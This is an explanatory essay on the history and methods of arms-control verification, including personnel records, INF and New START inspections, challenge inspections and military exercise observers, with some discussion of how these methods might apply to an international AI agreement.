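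Weapons produced before an agreement are especially hard to account for. At an American plant that made a motor-driven product, Melman's team tested whether inspectors could estimate a factory's past output from records of inputs such as water and electricity. The error was probably too large for checking weapons. The plant's workers had become steadily more productive, so old records did not fit the current relationship between inputs and output. The method would also miss diversion if a factory had always diverted the same share of its products, because the diversion would look like normal production.

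### Counting soldiers

Soldiers are harder to count than tanks. From 1973 to 1989, NATO and the Warsaw Pact held talks in Vienna on reducing their forces in central Europe. In 1976 the Warsaw Pact declared about 805,000 ground troops in the area, and NATO estimated that there were about 150,000 more. Some of the gap may have come from disagreement over whom to count, since soldiers in one army may do work that another gives to civilians. The two sides never settled the figure, and the talks ended without a treaty. In 1992 the parties to the CFE treaty agreed to declare and limit their troop numbers, though this agreement was not legally binding.

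The total number of personnel shows how large an army is but reveals little about what its people are working on. To find a secret weapons programme, a monitor needs to know who has the relevant skills and where those people have gone.

### Why people are harder to hide than plans

In January 1956 the American analyst Lewis Bohn proposed what he called "psychological inspection" in an unpublished memorandum. A RAND Corporation paper, *Psychological inspection* (1960), describes the idea as looking for violations "in people, not in places". Inspectors would focus on people who might know about a violation and use what they learned to supplement physical searches.

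A government can hide its plans more easily than the workforce of a large weapons programme, because workers have to be recruited, paid and replaced when they leave. Melman estimated that an intercontinental missile cost about $2 million to build and that an hour of labour cost about $5. On those figures, each missile took 400,000 hours of labour, or 200 person-years. Building 200 missiles in two years would therefore occupy 20,000 people, including those who made the materials and parts.

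If each of those 20,000 people has a one in 10,000 chance of reporting the programme in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86 percent. With only 200 people, it is about 2 percent.

This calculation assumes that the workers understand what they are building and decide independently. Both assumptions may be false. During the Second World War, most workers on the American atomic bomb project did not know what they were helping to make. In British-ruled Palestine, the Jewish underground army ran a network of secret arms workshops and smuggled in heavier weapons. Melman reports that an experienced British inspection force found no more than 1 percent of the illegal arms, and that the underground's leaders knew of no proven informer.

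Germany's democratic Weimar Republic (1919–1933) was more divided over secret rearmament, but people there still commonly saw helping the Allied inspectors as betrayal. In 1929, the magazine editor Carl von Ossietzky published an article exposing secret work on military aircraft, and a German court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

Melman therefore wanted treaties to make reporting a legal duty and to protect people who reported, if necessary by helping them leave the country. People would send reports by ordinary post, and inspectors would constantly mail test letters to check that nobody was opening or stopping them. He called this "inspection by the people". Polls commissioned for his study asked people in six countries whether they would report a secret attempt to make forbidden weapons. In Japan 83 percent said yes, in the United States 80 percent and in Britain 50 percent. Saying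 yes to a pollster is easy, and Melman did not expect everyone to act on their answer. He had no comparable data for the Soviet Union and thought inspectors there might get little help from the public.

### Szilard's reward and game

The physicist Leo Szilard also doubted that even an almost unlimited number of foreign inspectors could find hidden bombs in the Soviet Union. In *On Disarmament*, Szilard (1961) proposed relying on each country's own citizens, especially its scientists and engineers. An American who reported a major violation to an international commission would get a tax-free award of $1 million and could take it abroad. Szilard had discussed the general idea with Khrushchev in October 1960 and came to believe that the Soviet government would seriously consider it. He was less sure that the government could make its citizens feel safe enough to report violations.

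He also saw that people would stop looking if there was nothing to find, so he proposed a game in which small government committees would hide some bombs. The committees would earn bonuses for as long as the bombs stayed hidden, and citizens would earn rewards for finding them. For each bomb, the government would give the commission a sealed envelope describing the hiding place. It would add some envelopes containing blank paper so that nobody could work out the number of bombs by counting envelopes.

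Suppose the government deposits 100 descriptions and 100 blanks, and citizens find 50 bombs in a year. The commission sets aside the envelopes for those bombs, which leaves 150. If other governments open 50 of these at random, about 17 should describe bombs that are still hidden. They can then estimate that about 50 bombs remain and that citizens find half of the hidden bombs each year. If bombs hidden outside the game were just as easy to find, the chance that five of them would all stay hidden for two years would be about one in a thousand.

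A government might be able to hide a bomb better outside the game than within it, though Szilard argued otherwise. A cheating government could give the real secrets to its most loyal people and let less careful committees play the game.

### Scientists who disappear from view

A change in what scientists publish can also reveal a project. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals for responses to his work on nuclear fission. He found that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on the subject, and in April he wrote to Stalin, correctly, that they were probably working on a bomb. However, Soviet spies had already reported on the British project, so his letter was not the first warning.

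Melman suggested checking for missing specialists by sampling professional registers and the alumni lists of technical schools. If 3 percent of a country's missile engineers had joined a secret project, a random sample of 100 engineers would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. But inspectors will also fail to trace some engineers who have emigrated, died or changed careers. If these make up 5 percent of the engineers, a sample of 100 will have about five unexplained absences even when there is no secret project. Inspectors would learn more from a cluster, such as several specialists in the same field who disappeared in the same year.

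Young people are the easiest for inspectors to miss, because someone who goes straight from university to a secret laboratory has no public career that visibly stops. Inspectors would therefore also need records of what students had specialised in.

### Cross-checking a staff list

Suppose a military laboratory promises not to develop AI that selects targets. It declares 400 researchers, all working on logistics, and lets a neutral team see limited payroll and travel records.

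| Record | What the team finds | People still to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 430 people on researchers' salaries, 30 of them not on the list | 30 |
| Personnel files | 18 of the 30 were on leave or had left the laboratory | 12 |
| Publications | 7 of the 12 had published on identifying vehicles from the air but stopped two years ago | 7 |
| Travel | 5 of the 7 have made repeated trips to the same weapons test range | 5 |

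This does not prove a violation, since the five might be working on a permitted secret project, such as finding damaged supply trucks. But it gives the team specific people to ask about and a place to visit. The team should also consider the other seven of the 12, because a careful laboratory could have chosen people who had never published.

The laboratory also controls its own payroll, so the team needs a list from elsewhere. Suppose the team uses professional directories and conference programmes to identify 100 of the laboratory's researchers, and only 80 of them are on the declared list of 400. If that list covers about 80 percent of the staff, the true total is about 400 ÷ 0.8, or 500, which is 70 more than the payroll showed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. The staff estimate is rough because some of the 100 may have changed jobs, and it is probably too low if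 secret researchers are less likely to appear in public records.

### Personnel measures for AI

Harack and colleagues consider several ways to verify what AI researchers are doing. A state could let others check how it recruits and manages staff, restrict where key researchers travel and whom they meet, or limit the devices and software they use. It could also pass laws on what they may share. But the state could show inspectors all these rules and still influence its researchers through threats or loyalty tests that the inspectors never see.

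AI systems could in principle continuously watch every key researcher a state has declared. This would not show that the state had declared all of them, and the records would be extremely valuable to spies.

The parties could also agree to interviews, as the IAEA already does with declared nuclear staff. An interview is useful only if the person knows about the violation and is willing to talk. A state with much to hide can send people who know nothing or people it trusts to lie.

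Whistleblowing schemes are meant to make it safer to tell the truth. For example, each researcher could regularly travel to a neutral building and privately answer a single yes-or-no question about whether the state was complying. The other side would see only the combined result, which would reveal few military secrets and not identify anyone who reported a violation. But the state could keep the forbidden work away from everyone in the scheme or threaten to punish the whole group if anyone reported it.

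Harack and colleagues conclude that whistleblowing can help in fairly open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but they do not count on it for armed forces or secret government projects. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that interviews and whistleblowing programmes are likely to be effective and could cover AI models, development practices and chip production. They are more optimistic partly because they assume strong political support for an agreement, while Harack and colleagues plan for unfavourable conditions. The experience of Germany and Palestine supports the more cautious view for military projects. A commercial laboratory whose staff often change employers might be easier to check.

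An AI project may also need far fewer people than a missile programme, which would reduce the chance that someone reports it. Harack and colleagues expect AI development to become more automated over time, so staff lists may become less informative. They think counting advanced chips would be easier than accounting for everyone who might know a secret.

### Dangers of a list and ways to reduce them

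A rival could use a list of scientists to choose whom to recruit or kill. In 2007 the UN Security Council sanctioned the Iranian scientists Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani by name. A bomb injured Abbasi-Davani in 2010, assassins killed Fakhrizadeh in 2020, and an Israeli attack killed Abbasi-Davani in June 2025. The attackers probably did not need the UN's list to find them, but these cases give governments good reason to withhold their scientists' names from rivals.

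A state can reduce the danger by declaring job types instead of names, or by giving the names only to a neutral body. It can also use what Harack and colleagues call cryptographic escrow. The state adds a long random number to each entry, runs the result through a one-way mathematical function and hands over only the output, which serves as a digital fingerprint. The other side cannot work out the name from the fingerprint, and the state cannot later change the entry without producing a different one. If inspectors challenge an entry, the state reveals the name and random number, and the inspectors check that they produce the same fingerprint. The state can still submit a false list, and a delay before it reveals the entries gives it more time to benefit from the lie.

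Researchers' privacy is harder to protect. They may have had no say in the agreement, and payroll and travel records can reveal a great deal about their lives. The state can limit the list to people who work on covered projects, tell them when they are hired that they will be listed, and remove details such as home addresses. But inspectors cannot compare the records unless they can tell which entries belong to the same person. Replacing names with code numbers helps, though someone with an unusual travel history may still be easy to identify.

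A state can also falsify the list, but to do this convincingly it has to keep payroll, travel and employment records consistent for years, including when people change jobs. Staff lists are better at exposing large programmes than small ones, because keeping these records consistent would be difficult for 20,000 workers but much easier for a team of 50 recruited straight from university and paid through another organisation.

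An incomplete list of personnel can also cast suspicion on a state that no longer has banned weapons, as Iraq's did. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector for Iraq, told the Security Council in January 2003 that Iraq had named about 400 people from its past chemical, biological and missile programmes. Inspectors already knew of more than 3,500 from earlier interviews and documents. Iraq added only about 80 names when Blix asked for more, and the people his team asked to interview would not speak without an Iraqi official present.

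## Admitting inspectors

A declaration is worth more if the other side can visit the places it lists and count what is there. Treaties regulate inspectors in detail, including what they may carry, to limit what else they can learn. The INF Treaty of 1987 was the first Soviet-American arms agreement with extensive on-site inspections, and later treaties copied much of its procedure.

### One inspection from start to finish

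The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Suppose the Americans wanted to check one of the Soviet bases listed in the treaty's data.

Within a day of the treaty taking effect, each government gave the other lists of its proposed inspectors and aircrew, each with up to 200 names. The host issued visas valid for at least two years and gave inspectors much the same immunity as diplomats, but it could have an inspector removed for breaking the rules. The new American inspection agency rehearsed with mock inspections in the United States and Europe, according to *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency*.

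At least 16 hours before landing, the Americans told the Soviet side when the team would arrive, at which airport, and who was on it, but not which base it would inspect. The team leader named the base between four and 24 hours after landing. The Soviet side then had one hour to stop missiles and launchers from leaving the base and nine hours to get the team there, by a route the Soviet side chose. Nine hours is enough time to lock away documents, but hardly enough to remove a missile regiment without leaving traces.

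Inspectors could bring tape measures, scales, cameras and radiation detectors. The host examined everything at the airport to make sure it had no other function. Equipment left there stayed in a store that neither side could open alone. Inspectors could not take photographs themselves, so they asked an escort to take them with the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print.

At the base, the escorts handed over a site diagram and a count of the missiles and launchers present. Up to ten inspectors then had 24 hours to look around, or 32 if the escorts agreed. They could post people at the exits and search any vehicle large enough to carry a missile.

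A size rule protected most of the host's other secrets. Inspectors could look only into rooms, containers and vehicles large enough to hold a banned missile, one of its stages or its launcher. If a large object at a former base was covered, the host had to show that it was not a missile, perhaps by lifting part of the cover or weighing the object. This simple form of managed access worked because missiles are big. It would not help inspectors find something small, such as a warhead component or a piece of software.

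Inspectors raised any doubts with the escorts on the spot. If the explanation did not satisfy them, an escort photographed the object, and both the question and the photograph went into the report. The two sides had four hours after the inspection to finish and sign the report, and the host could add comments. The report was limited to facts. Governments could argue later, in a joint body called the Special Verification Commission, about whether anyone had broken the treaty.

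### Types of inspection

Treaties combine several types of inspection, because each type leaves gaps.

| Type | What inspectors check | Warning to the host | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (INF Treaty, first 90 days) | Whether the first declaration is accurate at each listed site | At most nine hours for a particular site | Anything at an unlisted site |
| Routine (IAEA) | Whether nuclear material at a declared plant matches its accounts | Usually between a day and a week | Work at an undeclared plant |
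| Short-notice (INF Treaty) | Whether listed and former bases still match the data | At most nine hours for a particular site | Violations at sites they do not choose |
| Permanent monitoring (INF Treaty) | Large vehicles leaving one factory | None, since inspectors are there day and night | Production anywhere else |
| Challenge (Chemical Weapons Convention) | Any place in one member state that another suspects | At least 12 hours before the team lands, then up to 108 hours before it gets inside | Small items and traces that the host can remove in time |

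The INF Treaty also let inspectors watch the destruction of missiles and make a closeout visit to confirm that a base had stopped its missile work. Short-notice inspections were subject to a quota. The treaty text in the State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* allows each side 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and ten a year for the last five, or 185 in all. By June 1994, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994), the two sides had made these visits:

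| Type | American visits to Soviet or former Soviet sites | Soviet or Russian visits to American sites |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 117 | 34 |
| Closeout | 100 | 27 |
| Destruction of missiles | 137 | 109 |
| Short-notice | 105 | 105 |

The Americans made many more baseline and closeout visits because the Soviet Union had declared 133 sites and the United States only 31. But each side used every short-notice inspection it was allowed in those six years. By the time inspections ended in May 2001, the Americans had made 540 and their treaty partners 311, according to International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). These totals suggest that the Americans kept using their whole quota and Russia used only about half of its own. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) gives 851 and 540 instead, but 851 is the sum of 540 and 311, so this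 looks like a mistake.

The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet and 846 American.

### Thirteen years at a factory gate

The INF Treaty let each side keep up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The Americans went to Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, and the Soviet inspectors to Magna, Utah. At Votkinsk the Americans lived on about two and a half acres and watched the traffic in 12-hour shifts. To leave the site, they had to ask a day in advance and take an escort.

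The Votkinsk plant had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a similar-looking stage. A canister that supposedly held an SS-25 might therefore contain an SS-20. The Americans could open eight canisters a year, and they built an X-ray machine, CargoScan, to examine the rest.

On 1 March 1990 a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant before the two sides had agreed that CargoScan was ready. Soviet officials had objected to how it stored images and to its safety procedures. The railcar waited under American observation until 9 March, when the plant announced that the railcar was leaving without a scan. The Americans protested and had the canister opened, but two more railcars left that day after only a manual inspection. The US Secretary of State complained to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both governments then spent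 five days at the plant and changed some of the procedures, and CargoScan was working by the end of the month. The right to open a canister gave the Americans another way to check what was inside while the two sides argued about CargoScan.

Monitoring under the INF Treaty ended on 31 May 2001. By then the Americans also had the right to watch the same gate under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, explains that START did not allow X-ray images, but monitors could measure each canister, look inside it and record the missile's serial number. The Russians lost their right under START to monitor an American plant in April 2001, after the United States had stopped making the missile concerned. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk until START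 expired in December 2009, as The Washington Times (2009) had reported they would. The arrangement was therefore one-sided for its last eight years, and the next treaty did not include it.

The ban on INF missiles was permanent, but the right to inspect lasted 13 years. The United States first accused Russia of a violation in July 2014, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019). Russia denied the accusation. The United States withdrew, and the treaty lapsed in August 2019. Extending the inspections beyond 13 years might not have prevented this, since the disputed weapon was a cruise missile and the Votkinsk plant made ballistic missiles.

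### Three inspections or seven

The number of inspections had already caused trouble in the talks on banning nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so American officials wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. In early 1963, Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven, down from about 20 (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Khrushchev felt cheated when the Americans asked for more than three because he thought one of their negotiators had told the Soviets that two to four would be enough, though the negotiator denied saying so.

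The two governments also disagreed about how inspections would work. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not technical calculations. Soviet officials worried about espionage too. The treaty the two governments signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which could be monitored from a distance. It did not ban underground tests, which both countries continued for more than 25 years.

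A simple example shows what a quota buys. Suppose a country has 50 sites, two of them in violation, and inspectors choose *n* sites at random each year and always recognise a violation when they visit one. The chance that they miss both in one year is

(50 − *n*)(49 − *n*) ÷ (50 × 49)

| Chance of finding at least one violation | 3 inspections a year | 7 inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 12% | 26% |
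| Five years, with a new random choice from all 50 sites each year | 46% | 78% |
| Five years, without visiting any site twice | 51% | 91% |
| One year, if other evidence has correctly narrowed the search to 10 sites | 53% | 93% |

Avoiding repeat visits helps only if the violations stay where they are. A government that knew inspectors would never return to a site could move its forbidden weapons to one they had already visited.

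These calculations only illustrate quotas. Inspectors under a test ban would have followed suspicious signals instead of choosing places at random, so the value of three or seven inspections depended on how good the signals were. In the example, three inspections guided by good evidence do twice as well as seven random ones. Better seismographs might have helped Washington more than four extra inspections.

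### The Joint Verification Experiments

A later dispute over underground tests led the two sides to try out their methods together. In 1974 they had agreed to limit underground explosions to 150 kilotons (150,000 tonnes of TNT), but American officials came to suspect that some Soviet tests were larger. They wanted to bury a cable near the explosion and measure how fast the shock wave crushed it, which depends on the size of the blast. The Soviet side preferred seismographs, which work from far away.

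In August 1988 Soviet scientists took their instruments to an American test in Nevada, and in September American scientists took theirs to a test at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk. Each side measured both explosions by both methods. A photograph that Panda and McKeon reproduce shows the two countries' flags flying together on the tower in Nevada.

The experiments let the Americans check their seismographs against a Soviet explosion of known size. Rock near Semipalatinsk carries seismic waves better than rock in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked larger from a distance than an American one of the same size. Allowing for this weakened the case that the Soviet Union had broken the limit. In 1990 the two governments agreed to let inspectors use both methods on larger tests, and the 1974 treaty came into force. By then both countries had nearly stopped testing, so there were few explosions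 for the inspectors to measure. But the experiments show that a visit can make remote monitoring more accurate long after it ends.

### Counting warheads under START and New START

The INF Treaty banned types of missile, so one missile of a banned type was a violation. START and its successor, New START, limited how many long-range weapons each side could have, so inspectors had to count the permitted ones. Satellite images can show how many missile silos and submarines there are, but not how many warheads a missile carries.

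Inspectors chose a missile, and the host opened its nose and showed them the warheads under covers. The covers had to hide each warhead's design but not the number of warheads. The United States complained that some Russian covers were so large, or so awkwardly placed, that its inspectors could not be sure how many warheads there were. The START annex *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles* sets out similar rules for other hidden objects, under which agreed sizes determine what inspectors may examine.

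New START, which came into force in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. According to *Nukes Without Limits?* (Dumbacher, 2026), its negotiators even agreed that inspectors could bring "two rolls of adhesive tape". The treaty also required regular exchanges of data, and a joint commission dealt with disputes.

One dispute was over the four launch tubes that the United States had closed on each of its missile submarines to stay within the limits. Russia complained that it could not confirm that the closures were irreversible. The complaint now looks reasonable. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) reports that a 2025 American law set aside $62 million for reopening the tubes after the treaty ended. The federation expects the work to take months or years.

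### New START since February 2026

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending data, notifications and flight-test measurements, and the United States responded in kind. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year, without verification. Liang (2026) writes in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States did not formally reply. The Russian foreign minister said on 11 February that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. Six months after the treaty expired, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that the two governments were not discussing a replacement.

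On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The presidents also set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). As of early December 2026, the United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, have no inspections and no treaty that requires them to exchange data on their strategic forces, though they still notify each other of missile launches.

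The years without inspections give some idea of how much outside observation can establish. The State Department concluded that Russia had not gone far above the limits after 2023 but might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Inspections would have given American officials more evidence, though they might not have settled the question, since inspectors look at only a few missiles.

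Michael Elliott, who represented the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, told Dumbacher that the ranges in intelligence estimates will widen without inspections and that commanders will probably ask for more weapons as a result. The same reasoning led American planners to buy too many weapons in the early 1960s. Elliott's prediction will be hard to test, because the United States has another reason to add warheads, the growing number of targets in China. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, recommends a modest increase to cover them.

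Inspections would also be slow to restart. Experienced inspectors used to train new ones, and Elliott says this no longer happens. The Federation of American Scientists considers inspections by any of the three powers implausible in the near future. It suggests agreements verified by satellites, which could track launchers and bombers but would not reveal how many warheads each missile carries.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

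Inspections under the INF Treaty and New START covered places that the parties had declared or agreed on. Since 1997, the Chemical Weapons Convention has gone further by letting any member request an inspection of any place in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) vote against it within 12 hours.

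The host cannot refuse the inspection, but it can use managed access. It may cover equipment, shut down computers or let inspectors enter only a random selection of rooms. It must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hid is unrelated to chemical weapons. Inspectors can watch the exits while the two sides negotiate.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though the United States has publicly accused several members of breaking the convention. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) argue in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that states do not ask for these inspections when a great power protects the suspect. That fits Syria, which joined in 2013 with Russian support and continued to use chemical weapons.

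A powerful friend is only part of the reason members don't request inspections. To choose the right building, the accuser may have to use secret intelligence, and the suspect could work out where it came from. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the suspect has cleaned up in time, the accuser will be embarrassed and the suspect will look innocent. The suspect might also request an inspection in return. The longer nobody uses the procedure, the more hostile the first request will seem. Members also have less confrontational options, such as asking for an explanation or for technical help. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Britain invited OPCW experts to test samples on its own territory, so they did not need access to Russia.

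The right may still discourage some violations, since a state cannot be sure that others will never use it, but nobody can measure this effect. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that under an agreement on AI, unusual computer activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. Governments would then have to agree in advance on what counts as unusual, and might argue about false alarms.

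### What sixty years of agreements show

Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In agreements between two states, the parties did the inspecting themselves in 95 percent of cases, and an international institution did it in 5 percent. In agreements among many states, an institution did it in 47 percent of cases. This makes sense, since two governments can arrange visits to each other more easily than a hundred can. A government also finds it harder to dismiss an institution's findings as a rival's propaganda.

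Institutions were eight to nine times as likely as national inspectors to use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that work all year. All ten promises not to interfere with satellites and other national technical means, and all seven bans on concealment, were in treaties between two states.

The institutions vary greatly in scale. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, while the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

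The figures count the mechanisms states wrote into treaties and do not measure how well they worked. A provision for challenge inspections that nobody has ever requested counts the same as the monitoring at Votkinsk. The data also leave out talks that failed because the parties could not agree on inspections, as in 1963. They are therefore better evidence of what states will accept than of what detects cheating. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring backed by inspections for AI data centres, but the historical pattern alone does not show that this would work.

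In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each kind, including those of the INF Treaty, START and New START, though his list could not include violations that nobody discovered. He also found that each of the strongest systems followed a weaker one. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for the long-range missiles that mattered more to them.

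### How inspections fail

The most common serious failure is that inspectors go to the wrong places. Before the 1990s the IAEA concentrated on plants that states had declared, and Baker notes that it repeatedly missed secret ones, most famously in Iraq. In response, its members agreed on wider rights to information and access, though states can choose whether to grant them. The agency still depends heavily on satellite images, interviews and tips from national intelligence services to find secret plants.

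The INF Treaty had a similar gap. In 1990 East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria disclosed that they had SS-23s, a Soviet missile banned by the treaty. The Soviet Union had transferred them before signing and had not declared them. American inspectors had checked every declared Soviet site, but these missiles belonged to other governments.

Hosts can also obstruct inspectors who reach the right site. In January 1991 American and British experts visited Soviet institutes that were secretly developing biological weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later moved to the United States, described how the hosts wasted time with long speeches and meals and hid the incriminating work. The visitors still left convinced that the programme existed, partly because the equipment made little sense for the purposes their hosts described. Obstruction can be evidence of a hidden programme,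 but Iraq shows how misleading that evidence can be.

Inspectors may spy, as the Americans did through the UN inspections in Iraq. The INF Treaty's rules on cameras and equipment made spying harder but could not stop inspectors from noticing things. Long says that New START inspections helped American intelligence understand Russian forces, and that Russia benefited in the same way. Each side may tolerate the other's gain when its own is similar, but inspections of only one country do not offer that balance.

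Governments may not act on what inspectors find. In 2016 and 2017, investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that the Syrian government had used chlorine and sarin. Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate in November 2017. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but this was a mild penalty for using weapons that the Chemical Weapons Convention bans completely.

Daley proposes that parties to an AI agreement decide in advance what counts as a serious breach and what the penalty will be. They would then have less to argue about after a breach, but a government would still have to be willing to impose the penalty. In the INF dispute, the United States spent more than four years trying to bring Russia back into compliance, and the strongest response available under the treaty was to withdraw.

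## Inviting observers and allowing overflights

Rivals that cannot agree on verifiable limits may still agree to let each other watch their forces. They have the most reason to do this during large exercises, because an army in training can look much like one about to attack. A neighbour that cannot tell the difference must put its own army on alert for every exercise or risk being surprised. In the summer of 1968, Soviet troops who had entered Czechoslovakia for an exercise were slow to leave, and in August the Soviet Union and its allies invaded.

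### The rules for exercises

The Helsinki Final Act, which 35 countries signed in 1975, required them to announce large exercises in advance but let them choose whether to invite observers. The Stockholm Document of 1986 made invitations compulsory for exercises above a certain size, and the Vienna Document later lowered the thresholds. The U.S. State Department's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* gives the details of the Helsinki and Stockholm rules, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) gives those of the 2011 version of the Vienna Document.

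| | Helsinki (1975) | Stockholm (1986) | Vienna (2011 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice required for | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Observers required for | No exercises | 17,000 troops | 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or more than 250 artillery pieces |
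| Soviet or Russian territory covered | Within 250 km of its European borders | Everything west of the Urals | Everything west of the Urals |

The thresholds were the last big dispute between East and West at Stockholm. NATO accepted higher figures than it wanted, but its military advisers did not think this would matter much, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*.

The Soviet Union made a larger concession by accepting inspections that it could not refuse. A country that suspected an unannounced exercise could send up to four inspectors. The host country had to admit them within 36 hours, and they could stay for 48 hours. No country had to accept more than three inspections a year. American inspectors first used this right in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

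The Stockholm rules also banned exercises of more than 40,000 troops unless the host had announced them by November of the previous year. For exercises of more than 75,000, the deadline was a year earlier. These rules made it harder to pass off a hastily assembled invasion force as a planned exercise, though they did not limit the size of anyone's army.

### Working out whether Zapad-2017 needed observers

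Russia and Belarus held an exercise called Zapad ("West") in September 2017. To decide whether to invite observers, a host first asks which troops belong to a single exercise under one operational command. It then counts them, including support troops, and compares the totals with the thresholds. Reaching the threshold in one category is enough. NATO (2017) published the figures that the Russian defence ministry had announced:

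| | Announced | Threshold for notice | Threshold for observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops | 12,700 | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Tanks | 250 | 250 | 300 |
| Artillery and rocket systems | 200 | 250 | More than 250 |
| Other armoured vehicles | 430 at most | 500 | 500 |

On these figures, the exercise required notice but was 300 soldiers below the threshold for observers. About 10,200 of the troops were in Belarus, which gave notice. Russia declined to give notice for the 2,500 on its own territory.

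The answer changes if other Russian exercises held at the same time were really part of Zapad. War on the Rocks reports that Russian troops were also exercising to the north and south of Belarus, and that Russia typically describes such exercises as under separate commands. The Strategist's *Zapad 2017* estimates the true total at about 48,000. Before the exercise, Germany's defence minister predicted up to 100,000. The Jamestown Foundation's *Zapad 2017* (2017) calls that figure massively exaggerated and the Russian claim certainly false.

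Belarus invited observers from seven nearby countries, according to RFE/RL's *Belarus Invites Observers To Monitor 'Zapad 2017' Exercises, But NATO Critical* (2017). NATO said this was not enough. If the exercise had crossed the threshold, every OSCE member could have sent two observers, and the host would have had to offer them all the same programme.

### What an observer can learn

Under the Vienna Document, the host briefs observers at least once a day, gives them a map and lets them talk to commanders and soldiers. They can bring binoculars, cameras and night-vision equipment if the host approves, and the document encourages the host to take them up in a helicopter. But the host chooses the route and can keep observers away from restricted sites.

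Observers see only part of an army, so they are not the best way to count it, but they can judge its readiness better than a satellite can. They can notice, for example, how many vehicles have broken down and whether the crews know how to use their equipment. They may also see signs that an attack is coming, such as large stocks of live ammunition or field hospitals ready to treat real casualties. In late January 2022, American officials told reporters that Russia had moved blood supplies close to Ukraine, which an exercise would hardly need.

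Observers can't see what a weapon's software does or read a general's war plans. They also can't reliably judge from an exercise how an army will perform in war, because commanders in an exercise usually know roughly what will happen next. In February 2022, many Western analysts who had watched Russia's exercises for years expected Kyiv to fall within days, but Russian columns ran short of fuel and stalled.

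The rules also cover only troops in the field. Observers at field exercises could not have reassured Soviet leaders about Able Archer, a November 1983 exercise in which NATO headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Some Soviet forces went on higher alert, though historians disagree about how alarmed Soviet leaders were.

### How states avoid observers

NATO officials told DW that Russia had declared fewer than 13,000 troops for every exercise since 1991. For Zapad-2013 it announced 12,000 or 12,500, while later estimates were at least 75,000. A state can report such a low figure by giving a false count or by splitting one exercise into several. It can also move troops before the official start and keep them in place after the official end.

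A host can also call the exercise unannounced. The rules allow these "snap" exercises so that armies can test whether their troops can respond without warning. The host gives notice only when the exercise begins and must invite observers only if it lasts more than 72 hours. In late February 2014, Russia held a snap exercise with about 150,000 troops while its soldiers were seizing Crimea. Outsiders usually cannot prove that the troops knew about such an exercise in advance.

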